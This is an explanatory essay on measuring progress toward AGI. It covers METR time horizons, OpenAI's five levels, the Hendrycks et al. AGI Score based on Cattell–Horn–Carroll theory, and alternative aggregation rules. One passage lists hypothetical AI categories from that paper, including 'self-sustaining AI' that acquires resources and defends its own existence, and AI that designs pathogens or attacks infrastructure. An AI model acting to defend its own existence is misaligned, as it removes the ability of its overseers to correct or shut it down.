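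METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the time horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. Two months later METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. So in the year Altman expected agents to start work, OpenAI's main model had a horizon of about half a working day. In May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours".

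Sixteen hours is two eight-hour working days. If "several" means at least three, Level 3 requires a 24-hour horizon, and METR warns that its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours. On this reading, the best models of spring 2026 were therefore close to Level 3, but METR's tasks could not show whether one had reached it.

METR's figures also differ from Bloomberg's description because they measure the time a person would need, while "spend several days taking actions" seems to mean the time the system runs. If running time were the measure, a fast model that finishes two days of human work in an hour might never reach Level 3, while a slow one could reach it by taking three days over a job that a person could do in an afternoon. Human time is therefore the more useful measure.

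A 50% success rate is also low for someone who wants to delegate a job without supervising it. If a job has four parts, an agent does each correctly 80% of the time, and one failure spoils the job, the agent finishes it correctly only about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The reported definition of Level 3 doesn't include a success rate, so it is unclear whether this agent would qualify.

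OpenAI's figures suggest that people still had to watch its agents closely. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. An agent that often needs help during a single day's task can't work alone for several days, so on a strict reading the research intern falls short of Level 3, even though some of its tasks are long enough.

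According to The Decoder, Mustafa Suleyman, by then head of Microsoft's AI division, predicted in 2024 that reliable agents would not arrive until GPT-6. GPT-6 Astra came out in the same month as OpenAI's announcement.

### Level 4 and OpenAI's mathematical results

OpenAI has stronger evidence for Level 4, most of it from mathematics. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about the planar unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to place a given number of points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly distance 1 apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, while four points at the corners of two equilateral triangles with sides of length 1 and a shared side give five. Erdős conjectured that for large numbers of points, no arrangement could do much better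 than a suitably scaled square grid, so a disproof means that some arrangements do.

Mathematicians had worked on this well-known problem for nearly 80 years, so the model could not simply have looked up the answer. By any ordinary standard, a person who solved it would have come up with something new.

More results followed in the summer, when OpenAI released ten proofs with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The programmer Willison (2026) called this a decent level of transparency but wanted to see the prompts. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution.

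The number of failures matters a lot. Suppose every attempt cost $2,000. If OpenAI tried 12 problems and solved ten, each solution cost $2,400. If it tried 1,000 and solved ten, each solution cost $200,000 and the model failed 99% of the time. The ten proofs would be equally correct in both cases, but only the first result would suggest that the model can solve such problems reliably. The reported definition of Level 4 doesn't specify whether occasional success is enough.

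In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 maths manuscripts written by a model that was not yet public. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* that many came with Lean proofs and that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the rest. Luck is unlikely to explain so many results, but the release doesn't give a success rate.

Mathematics is also a favourable field for a machine because a computer can fully check a formal proof. A new drug or engine has to work in the physical world, and testing it can take years. "New innovations" presumably includes drugs and engines too, so the proofs show Level 4 ability in mathematics but do not establish it in other fields.

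It is also unclear whether an innovator must choose its own problems. Erdős posed the unit distance problem, and the research intern does well-defined tasks while, OpenAI says, "people still set our research priorities". The intern clearly satisfies the weaker phrase, "aid in invention", but its definition doesn't require it to have new ideas. The unit distance result is a better candidate for the stronger phrase. Many mathematicians have become famous for answering other people's questions, and it would be odd to hold a machine to a stricter standard.

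### Problems with the order of the levels

Each step up the Google DeepMind scale requires performance at a higher percentile of skilled adults. OpenAI's levels describe different kinds of use, and it isn't obvious that a system must reach them in order. For example, a small removal firm does the work of an organisation, but nobody in it needs a doctorate or has to invent anything, so a system that ran one would be at Level 5 without having reached Level 2 or Level 4.

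In 2026, OpenAI's models produced new mathematics, which is evidence of Level 4, while its agents often needed help within a single working day, which counts against Level 3. These findings may concern different models, but one model could easily show both, because finding a proof takes long reasoning and few actions in the outside world. A model that qualifies for Levels 1, 2 and 4 but not Level 3 is a Level 4 system if the highest level counts, and a Level 2 system if it must reach the levels in order. OpenAI's reported wording doesn't make clear which rule applies.

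Altman gave a reason for one step, remarking that Level 2 enables Level 3. This is plausible, since agents have to plan and better reasoning should therefore lead to better agents. The step from Level 3 to Level 4 is harder to justify this way, since an inventor need not be able to run errands for several days.

The reported levels also lack a way to measure them. Axios thought that OpenAI and its competitors might be "transferring their hand-waving from one set of words to another", since "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to define as AGI. A history PhD, for example, isn't trained to solve physics problems, so the result of a Level 2 test would depend on which PhDs the testers recruited.

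OpenAI gave more specific assessments of its models elsewhere. When it released o1, it rated the model "medium risk" on a separate safety scorecard, based on findings about persuasion and about nuclear, biological and other weapons. In the January 2025 interview, Altman cited ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles on which 85% counted as a pass, and said that OpenAI's new model had scored 87.5%. Outsiders could compare that score with other models' scores, but they had no similar way to check whether o1 was at the beginning of Level 2.

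Axios also said that neither OpenAI's nor Google's levels refer to AI that acts on its own initiative. This is wrong about Google DeepMind, because Morris and colleagues have a separate scale of autonomy. It is partly right about OpenAI, since a Level 3 agent works alone for days but on a job that a user gave it.

### AGI and superintelligence on the scale

None of the five levels is labeled AGI. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked whether OpenAI would claim AGI at Level 5, at Level 4 if an AI helped to cure cancer, or at a later Level 6. She suspected the company might prefer to leave this open. At the time, OpenAI's board had the authority to decide when the company had reached AGI, and that decision would have ended some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology.

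The Decoder equated Level 5 with AGI as defined in OpenAI's charter, a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The two definitions overlap but differ. An AI that did all the work of a small accounting firm and was useless for most other work would fit the wording of Level 5 but not the charter's definition. Conversely, a system might beat individual workers at most jobs and still fail to coordinate hundreds of them. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already applied the term "AGI" in 2023 to language models that OpenAI would place at Level 1, which supports Altman's remark that someone would call each level AGI.

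Level 5 may lie beyond human-level AI. No one person can design, build and certify an airliner, so a system that did an aircraft manufacturer's work would outperform any individual. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a system that achieves this by combining many smaller intellects a "collective superintelligence". OpenAI has used a higher standard for superintelligence, AI more intelligent than all humans put together, but doing a manufacturer's work would not require that. A Level 5 system that did only the work of a two-person shop might not meet either standard.

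TIME reported that Altman said in December 2024 there would be "a long continuation from what we call AGI to what we call superintelligence", and soon afterwards he wrote that OpenAI was beginning to aim for superintelligence. The scale ends at Level 5 and has no steps for the period between AGI and superintelligence.

Even inside OpenAI, AI was not doing the work of a whole organisation in October 2026. In *The future of the firm*, two young employees, Asirvatham and Mokski, described managing teams that apparently consist of AI agents. They expect AI to enter companies beneath, beside and between human workers, but in their account people still run the firm. The essay gives their own views, not the company's.

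### The scale as a product roadmap

Most of these objections matter less if the scale is a roadmap for staff and investors, and there is good evidence that it was meant as one. OpenAI showed it first to employees, planned to show it to investors and wanted feedback from both. The products also came in roughly the planned order, with ChatGPT in 2022, o1 in 2024 and agents after that. A roadmap doesn't need percentiles, and its steps can follow the order in which a company intends to build things, even if a later step is technically possible earlier. It can also guide spending. Kantrowitz noted in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026) that OpenAI had shut down video generation and was preparing a "superapp" for business and coding, which fits a plan to move from chatbots to agents.

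The defence is weaker for the claims OpenAI made with the scale. Bloomberg described the levels as a way to track progress towards AI that can outperform humans, and executives used them to report how far the company had come. OpenAI needs no test to say it intends to build agents next, but it does need one to support a claim that it has nearly reached the problem-solving ability of a person with a doctorate. An investor who heard that claim in July 2024 had no agreed way to check it.

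## The AGI Score built on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory

OpenAI's reported levels came without tests, but *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) sets out a detailed test. It divides human mental ability into 47 small groups of tasks, or cells, each worth between one and six percentage points. A system's AGI Score is the sum of its marks on all the cells, and a system that scores 100% is AGI. The paper's 33 authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Gary Marcus, who had offered Musk the bet on five tasks. The list of abilities comes from psychologists, who had spent decades working out what a test of human intelligence should cover.

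### The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory

The Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory combines two lines of work. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has acquired. His student John Horn extended this pair to nine or ten broad abilities, including memory, visual processing and speed. Separately, John Carroll re-analysed more than 460 sets of test results and in 1993 published a model with three layers.

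The bottom layer contains narrow abilities, such as repeating a short list of words. The middle layer contains broad abilities, each of which covers several narrow ones that tend to correlate. Working memory, for example, includes both repeating a list and sorting it in one's head. The top layer is the general factor, *g*, which links the broad abilities.

McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, describes how the two models came to share a name. In March 1986, Carroll and Horn met Richard Woodcock, an author of the Woodcock–Johnson intelligence tests, in Dallas. The meeting led to a new edition of those tests, the first individually administered battery to broadly follow Cattell and Horn's theory. In 1999, Woodcock persuaded Horn and Carroll to accept the joint label because one publisher was preparing new editions of both the Woodcock–Johnson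 and Stanford–Binet tests, and their authors needed a common vocabulary.

Horn and Carroll disagreed about *g*, despite the shared label. Horn thought it was a statistical by-product that did not correspond to anything in the brain. Carroll thought it might have a biological basis, though he conceded that it could be a "mathematical artifact". McGrew therefore recommends speaking of CHC theories in the plural. The dispute has little effect on the AGI Score, which does not estimate *g* and uses the middle layer, where the two models largely agree.

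Test publishers had practical reasons to adopt CHC theory. Psychologists had often interpreted intelligence tests with ad hoc rules or with older theories that the tests weren't designed around. CHC theory let publishers design a group of subtests for each broad ability they wanted to measure. A school psychologist can then see that a child with an average total score reasons well but works slowly, and can compare the result with one from another publisher's test. According to McGrew, most major intelligence tests given to one person at a time are now based on the theory.

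Critics have called the evidence for the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory circular because the Woodcock–Johnson authors used the theory to design their tests and then used the results to support it. McGrew accepts the gist of this criticism for the early years but thinks later work has answered it. He cites a study that combined data from six test batteries and more than 3,900 people and supported the theory's classification of 65 of 66 tests. He is not neutral, since he co-wrote the third edition of the Woodcock–Johnson and is also an author of the AGI paper.

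The number of broad abilities has also changed. According to *Giftedness*, a review of theories of high ability, Carroll listed eight, and a later version of the CHC model has 16. So an AGI score based on the theory need not have exactly ten parts.

### The definition and its neighbours

Hendrycks and colleagues count a system as AGI if it equals or surpasses "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", where versatility means breadth and proficiency means depth. The comparison is with one such person, so a system does not need the combined expertise of every lawyer, surgeon and engineer. The definition does not cover physical skills.

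The paper separates AGI from six other kinds of AI, any of which might arrive earlier or later:

- Pandemic AI could design and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic.
- Cyberwarfare AI could plan and carry out complex attacks on power grids, financial systems or other critical infrastructure.
- Self-sustaining AI could run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its own existence.
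- Recursive AI could do all of AI research and development without human input and produce much more advanced systems.
- Superintelligence would greatly exceed human performance in virtually every domain of interest.
- Replacement AI would do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, which is closer to Replacement AI than to AGI in this sense. Hendrycks and colleagues also reject profit as a measure, because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. OpenAI and Microsoft had reportedly treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. A low AGI Score does not guarantee safety, since a system could know enough virology to be dangerous and still be unable to follow a rhythm.

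### The ten domains

Each of the ten domains counts for 10% of the AGI Score. The table shows the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave to OpenAI's 2023 release of GPT-4 and to GPT-5, from 2025.

| Domain | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, popular culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | spelling, understanding documents, essays, proofreading | 6% | 10% |
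| Mathematics | arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | logic, finding rules, planning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | holding and changing words, sounds and images | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | remembering new information days later | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | recognising and generating images, mental rotation | 0% | 4% |
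| Auditory processing | transcribing speech, speaking naturally, rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | reading, reacting, comparing, moving a pointer | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The total is the sum of the ten domain scores. For GPT-4 it is 8 + 6 + 4 + 0 + 2 + 0 + 4 + 0 + 0 + 3 = 27, and for GPT-5 it is 9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57. Of the 30 points that separate the models, 13 come from mathematics and reasoning and ten from images and sound, which the original GPT-4 could not handle. The two models scored the same on memory storage, memory retrieval and speed.

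An earlier version of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a total of 58%, and the later version gave it 57%. The earlier summary table had 5% for working memory, but the breakdown of that domain (2% for text, 0% for sound, 1% for images and 1% for combinations of these) added up to 4%. The later version has 4% in both places. Neither version explains the change, but it looks like the correction of an error, since GPT-5's marks in the individual cells stayed the same. The later version also changed the standard for general knowledge from what is familiar to "most members of society" to what is familiar to "most well-educated people".

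The ten domains follow CHC theory closely but not exactly. Speed combines three of the theory's broad abilities into one domain. Storage and retrieval are separate domains because recent versions of the theory treat them as two abilities instead of one. A system that cannot store anything therefore loses ten points rather than five.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of rival definitions of AGI, argues that borrowing the list has an advantage. Psychologists drew it up before the dispute about AI, so nobody can drop a domain after a model fails it without openly revising the definition. The audit adds that the theory's independence does not extend to the tests for AI or their weights, which Hendrycks and colleagues chose themselves.

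### Reasoning and memory storage, cell by cell

The reasoning domain has five cells.

| Cell | Points | Evidence | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 2 | 86% on LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic problems | 0 | 2 |
| Induction | 4 | percentile among people on Raven's Progressive Matrices | 0 | 2 |
| Theory of mind | 2 | at least 87.5% on FANToM and 85.4% on ToMBench, which test what characters know or believe | 0 | 2 |
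| Planning | 1 | at least 90% on Natural Plan and on PlanBench BlocksWorld | 0 | 1 |
| Adaptation | 1 | fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | 0 | 0 |

In Raven's matrices, the test-taker works out the rule behind a grid of patterns and picks the missing piece. The researchers keep two private sets, each with a picture version and one described in words. They average a model's percentiles across the two sets, separately for pictures and for words. For each average, the model gets no points below the 50th percentile, one point from the 50th up to the 90th, and two points at the 90th or above.

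The published table gives only the total for this cell, so GPT-5's two points could have come from different combinations of verbal and visual scores. A model that reaches the 95th and 89th percentiles on the verbal sets (an average of 92) and the 60th and 30th on the visual sets (an average of 45) gets 2 + 0 = 2 points. A model that averages 55 on each version gets 1 + 1 = 2. GPT-5 may well have resembled the first model, since it scored nothing for visual reasoning elsewhere in the test.

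In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by an unstated rule and hears only whether each choice was right. The rule later changes without warning, for instance from colour to shape, and the person has to notice, drop the old rule and find the new one. GPT-5 made too many mistakes to earn the point.

Reasoning tests predict people's performance on other mental tests well. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that the same holds for AI, so the AGI Score gives reasoning no more weight than any other domain.

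Memory storage has three parts, which the appendix breaks down into nine tests. Associative memory (four points) covers linking faces or voices to names, following a user's preferences, and carrying out a procedure when given its name. Meaningful memory (three points) covers recalling the gist of a story, the gist of a film, and the details of past conversations. Verbatim memory (three points) covers recalling short texts, sets of items, and drawings.

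All nine tests follow the same pattern. The tester shows the system something new, lets it go through other experiences, and then asks about it in a new session. The interval is typically "48 hours' worth of experiences", or a week's worth for some tests. External tools such as internet search must be off. In one test, the system sees 10 to 20 words and must later name them with at least 90% precision and 90% recall. If it gives 19 words for a list of 20 and 18 are correct, its recall is 18/20 (90%) and its precision is 18/19 (95%), so it passes. With three wrong words instead of one, its precision falls to 18/21 (86%), and it fails.

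GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0 out of 10 on long-term memory storage. A language model doesn't learn from use as a person learns from experience, so it can't recall in one session what it read in an earlier one. GPT-5 can answer questions about a long document while the text is still in its input, but this earns points under reading and working memory.

The paper doesn't say how much text or video counts as 48 hours' worth of experience for a machine. A model can read in a minute what would take a person a day, so two testers could set very different delays.

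### Grading by hand

Hendrycks and colleagues describe their definition as a list of task descriptions with examples, rather than a dataset or an automatic evaluation. Anyone can check by hand whether a system can do the tasks. The researchers worried that automatic tests built on fixed datasets usually cover only part of the ability they are named after, and that AI companies sometimes train on material very similar to the questions. With a list of tasks, testers can replace an old dataset with a better one without changing the definition.

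Existing datasets and exams serve as evidence in two ways. Some results are sufficient, so a good score earns the points unless the tester finds a problem. For example, a model earns both points for arithmetic if it scores above 95% on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and has not memorised the questions. The tester can check for memorisation by rewording a problem or changing its numbers. Other results are necessary but not sufficient. A model must score above 85% on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, to be proficient at image recognition, but it can still fail if it does badly on the tester's own blurred or partly hidden pictures.

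The science cell illustrates the procedure. It covers physics, chemistry and biology, and uses Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for university credit and which have a top grade of 5. If a model gets a 5 in chemistry and biology and a 3 in physics, and does equally well in chemistry and biology when the tester rephrases the questions, it is proficient in two subjects. It earns the full two points because the cell measures whether a system has a good grounding in science, which doesn't require mastery of every branch.

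Many parts of the AGI Score don't reflect progress until a model reaches a cut-off. A model earns the four points for avoiding hallucinations, or invented facts, only if its hallucination rate is below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A model that cut its rate from 50% to 6% would be far more trustworthy but gain no points. Visual perception has five tasks. Proficiency at one earns two points and proficiency at all five earns four, so a model proficient at four presumably gets the same mark as a model proficient at one.

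Some cells have no dataset, and testers score them by listening or looking. For example, two points are for speech that sounds natural rather than robotic, and listeners can easily disagree about that. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people will arrive at different scores, and they leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the definition also leaves unclear whether a system passes if it succeeds only when somebody prompts it. Suppose a model fails a planning problem but solves it after the tester adds "list the constraints, then check each one". One grader might attribute the success to the model's ability and another to the tester's.

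The researchers graded GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode and noted that it is often slow when it "thinks" before answering. Longer thinking tends to help with hard reasoning problems but counts against a model in the speed domain, so graders who chose different modes for the same model could get different totals.

### What 100% requires

A typical well-educated adult would not score 100%. Full marks for induction require the 90th percentile on Raven's matrices, and full marks in mathematics require competition-level algebra and some multivariate calculus. The speed tests require only the average performance of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the high standard and explain that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the tested abilities, which is more than having a degree.

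The number of cells makes the standard even harder to meet. If an adult had a 95% chance of full marks on each of the 47 cells, and the results were independent, the chance of full marks on all of them would be 0.95^47, or about 9%. People who do well in one cell tend to do well in others, so the true figure would be higher, but most such adults would still miss a few points. The paper gives totals for two models but none for people, so nobody knows what a sample of graduates would score.

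The tests also favour some well-educated people over others. They are in English, and Hendrycks and colleagues label the culture examples, such as giving the next word of the song "White Christmas", US-centric. They also list the selective choice of knowledge topics and the absence of bodily skills as limitations, and call equal weights one reasonable choice among several.

The most serious reservation in "A Definition of AGI" is that the total score can hide a severe deficit. A system could score 90% overall and 0% for memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. The paper therefore recommends reporting the cognitive profile, meaning the separate results for each ability, alongside the total.

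The evidence needed to support the total score also depends on how people use it. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) distinguishes scores that describe results on a set of tests, scores that measure an underlying capability, and scores that predict something else. Using GPT-5's 57% as a description requires little more than correct marking and addition. Using it as a measure of general intelligence also requires evidence that the tests capture the same abilities in a machine as in people. Hendrycks and colleagues do not offer the score as a direct predictor of automation.

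### Long contexts, search tools and saved memories

AI developers work around a model's poor memory by putting whole codebases or long records into the context window, the text a model can take in at once. They also connect the model to a search engine or database so that it can look up facts it might otherwise invent. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area makes up for a serious weakness in another, and they argue that this creates a brittle illusion of generality. Long contexts require a lot of computation, can overload a model's attention and, in their view, will not work for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. Search retrieves stored facts but does not give a system a lasting memory of its own interactions with people.

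The opposing view is that only results matter, which is also the first principle of the Levels of AGI. On this view, a system that recalls a client's preferences a week later has remembered them, whether it stored them in its weights or in a file. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a similar argument about people. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook he always carries, and argued that the notebook plays the same role for him that memory plays for others.

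ChatGPT's memory feature, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, saves details from a user's conversations outside the model and supplies them to it in later ones. A system with this feature could plausibly remember to use the Oxford comma, recall a phone number or say what the user discussed yesterday. Tests like these, which mostly need only text, account for six of the ten points for storage. Hendrycks and colleagues ban external tools such as internet search in this domain but don't mention memory features. GPT-5's score of zero for storage suggests that they didn't count them.

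The ban on external tools makes sense if the aim is to compare the same ability in people and machines. A psychologist testing a patient's memory takes away the patient's notebook, because reading out answers doesn't show what the patient remembers. But the paper makes an exception for questions about current affairs, such as who is president of the United States, and testers leave search on for these. This is sensible because a model's training ends on a fixed date, but it means that the score counts one workaround, search, as general knowledge.

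The claim about long contexts can be checked roughly. A person who listened to speech for 16 waking hours a day, at 150 words a minute, would hear 144,000 words each day. Language models process text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word, so this is roughly 192,000 tokens. A context window of a million tokens, which some models had by 2025, would hold about five such days. Long contexts can cover days of conversation, but not months, and video would fill them much sooner.

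Agents have also achieved more with workarounds than the word "brittle" implies. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours in METR's tests, although there is no sign that it could store new experience in its weights. But an agent doing software work can reread its own files, so the result may not apply to work that depends on months of experience with colleagues.

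The disagreement is easier to resolve if we separate remembering a fact from learning through practice. A saved note can reproduce a phone number perfectly, but it captures much less of what a salesperson learns over 200 calls about hearing when a customer is about to hang up. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to care most about learning through practice, since they write of "genuine learning" and suggest a module that continually adjusts a model's weights. Their tests, however, mostly check recall. Even the test of learned procedures asks a system to repeat steps it was taught a week earlier, which it could do with good notes. A test of whether a system improves with practice would measure what notes leave out, without needing a ban on tools.

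Reporting results both with and without aids would also help. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes measuring the share of items a system recalls after a day or a week, and includes a condition with no tools. The paper treats the CHC domains as covering what a system can think, and its own scale as covering what the system can reliably do. GPT-5 could then keep its zero for unaided storage, and a second score could show how much of the gap its memory feature closes.

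### Later models

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still showed results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, although OpenAI and its competitors had released many models since. Anyone may grade a newer system, but researchers were still using the old scores. For example, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical study of how heavy use of AI might affect human thinking, took its machine scores from the 2025 paper.

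Results on other tests are relevant to a few of the cells that GPT-5 failed. One is adaptation, which Hendrycks and colleagues relate to ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs these tests, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that the best frontier model scored below 1%. Six months later, it reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that this model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. GPT-6 Astra would probably pass the much simpler card-sorting test used for the adaptation cell, but the cell can't be scored without an actual result.

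The same report also bears on the dispute over workarounds. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used context-management features that OpenAI had designed. Its total for adaptation might therefore depend on whether a grader counts such features as part of the system.

The evidence on induction is weaker. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the original puzzles, which also require finding a rule from examples. But an OpenAI model had already scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI by January 2025, and GPT-5 earned only half the points for induction later that year. A high score on those puzzles evidently does not guarantee full marks on Raven's matrices, especially when they are presented as pictures.

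The most striking advances since 2025 would not raise the AGI Score, because the definition asks only for the abilities of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had 10 out of 10 for mathematics, so a model that disproves a conjecture of Erdős gets the same mark as one that reliably passes a calculus exam. The 43 points GPT-5 lacked are therefore mostly for abilities that get less attention, such as remembering last week's conversation, finding a path through a maze or reacting quickly to a sound.

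In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues judged a score of 100% unlikely within a year, because it would require solving several hard problems, including hallucinations, continual learning and spatial navigation. A year later, no published grading contradicted them. Because tools are banned, a model scoring 100% would have to retain new information between sessions without outside help and pass every other cell, including the single point for judging music.

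## How the averaging rule changes the AGI Score

The Levels of AGI framework grades a system by whether it reaches a standard on "most" tasks, while the AGI Score adds up ten domains worth ten points each. Because the points are added, a strong domain can make up for a weak one. A system with no long-term memory storage, the case Hendrycks and colleagues warn about, can still score 90% if it gets full marks in the other nine domains, the same total as a system that scores 90% in every domain.

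Besides reporting the cognitive profile, as they recommend, researchers could change how the total itself is calculated.

### Generalized means

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages called generalized means. For *n* domain scores *x*, each between 0 and 1, the formula is

M_p = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The formula raises each score to the power *p*, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/*p*. The value of *p* sets how far a high score can make up for a low one. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary (arithmetic) mean. As *p* approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. At *p* = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. When *p* is very negative, the result is close to the lowest score, however high the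 others are.

The table applies these rules to a system that scores 90% and 10% in its two domains, and to GPT-5. The third column uses GPT-5's later published profile (0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3), which totals 57%. Neither Hendrycks and colleagues nor Fourati published the figures below the first row of that column. Fourati used the earlier profile, which totals 58%.

| Rule | Scores of 90% and 10% | GPT-5, calculated from the 57% profile | GPT-5, as Fourati reports it |
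|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1 (arithmetic mean) | 50% | 57% | 58% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 40% | 49% | 50% |
| *p* near 0 (geometric mean) | 30% | 0% | 16% |
| *p* = −1 (harmonic mean) | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| very negative *p* (lowest score) | 10% | 0% | not given |
| average over all *p* from −1 to 1 | 32% | 22% | 24% |

At *p* = 0.5, for example, the square roots of GPT-5's ten scores add up to about 7.005. Their average is 0.7005, and squaring it gives 0.49. The geometric mean is 0 because GPT-5 scored 0 for memory storage, which makes the product of the scores 0.

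Fourati considers the lowest domain score impractical as a measure of progress because it doesn't change until the weakest domain improves. Under it, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get 0%. He considers the arithmetic mean too generous. His own measure is therefore the average of M_p over all *p* from −1 to 1, which is the area under the curve of M_p divided by the width of the interval. GPT-4 scores 7% on this measure and GPT-5 scores 24%.

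### What the 24% depends on

Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth because the formula breaks down at a zero when *p* is negative. This floor is the only reason his geometric mean for GPT-5 is 16% and not 0%, although he describes it as too small to affect the scores. On the 57% profile, the geometric mean is 31% with a floor of one thousandth, 15% with one millionth, and 8% with one billionth. The average over *p* changes less, from 22% without a floor to 23% with his.

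The range of *p* matters more. If *p* ran from 0 to 1 instead of from −1 to 1, the same profile would score about 45%. Averaging avoids choosing a single value of *p* but requires choosing a range, which is just as hard to justify.

Fourati also compares his results with other tests. GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18%, depending on the version of the model, on the visual reasoning puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, another reasoning test. These figures are closer to his scores of 24% and 7% than to the arithmetic means of 58% and 27%, which he takes as support for his measure. This is weak evidence, because a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another. His appendix reports that GPT-5.1, a slightly newer model, scored 94% on a 2025 mathematics competition, and a comparison with that test would make the arithmetic mean look more accurate.

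Development economists have had a similar argument about the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income into one number for each country. In 2010 its compilers switched from the arithmetic to the geometric mean so that the three parts would no longer be perfect substitutes for each other, as VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* explains. *The First Law of Development Stats* (2010), a blog post from NYU DRI, a research institute at New York University, complained that the new method made Africa look worse. Another NYU DRI post, *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010), replied that people should judge a method by its principles and not by whether they like its results. Likewise, the feeling that 24% or 57% is the right AGI Score for GPT-5 is a poor reason to choose a formula.

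### Weights and the list of domains

The arithmetic total also depends on the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten domains equally to prioritise breadth. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weighting amounts to a strong claim that all the abilities matter equally. He argues that a slow system can still learn, but one that retains nothing can't build on experience.

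He proposes basing the weights on how strongly each ability correlates with the general factor in human test results and on a judgement about which abilities the others rely on. His example weights are 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 12% for working memory, 12% for reading and writing combined, 8% each for vision and hearing, 7% each for memory storage and memory retrieval, and 6% for speed.

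The next table recalculates both models' totals from the 27% and 57% profiles under these weights and several other changes.

| Change | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| none (ten equal domains) | 27% | 57% |
| leave out speed | 27% | 60% |
| count memory storage twice | 25% | 52% |
| count all three memory domains twice | 25% | 50% |
| merge memory storage and retrieval into one domain | 28% | 61% |
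| split speed into three domains | 25% | 50% |
| use Reynolds's example weights | 30% | 64% |

Leaving out speed removes 3 of GPT-5's 57 points and 10 of the 100 available, which gives 54/90, or 60%. Merging storage (0%) and retrieval (40%) produces a single domain at 20%, so the total is 55/90, or 61%. One plausible grouping of the ten speed tests splits speed into three domains. GPT-5 passes three of the five tests of quick searching, reading, writing and arithmetic, but fails all four tests of reaction and comparison and the one test of moving a pointer. It therefore scores 60%, 0% and 0% in the three domains.

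These changes to the list of domains are all plausible. Reynolds describes storage and retrieval as parts of one broad factor, and the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory itself divides speed into several abilities. Merging storage and retrieval has an even larger effect on the geometric mean. It removes the only zero from GPT-5's profile and raises the result from 0% to 54%, although the model is unchanged.

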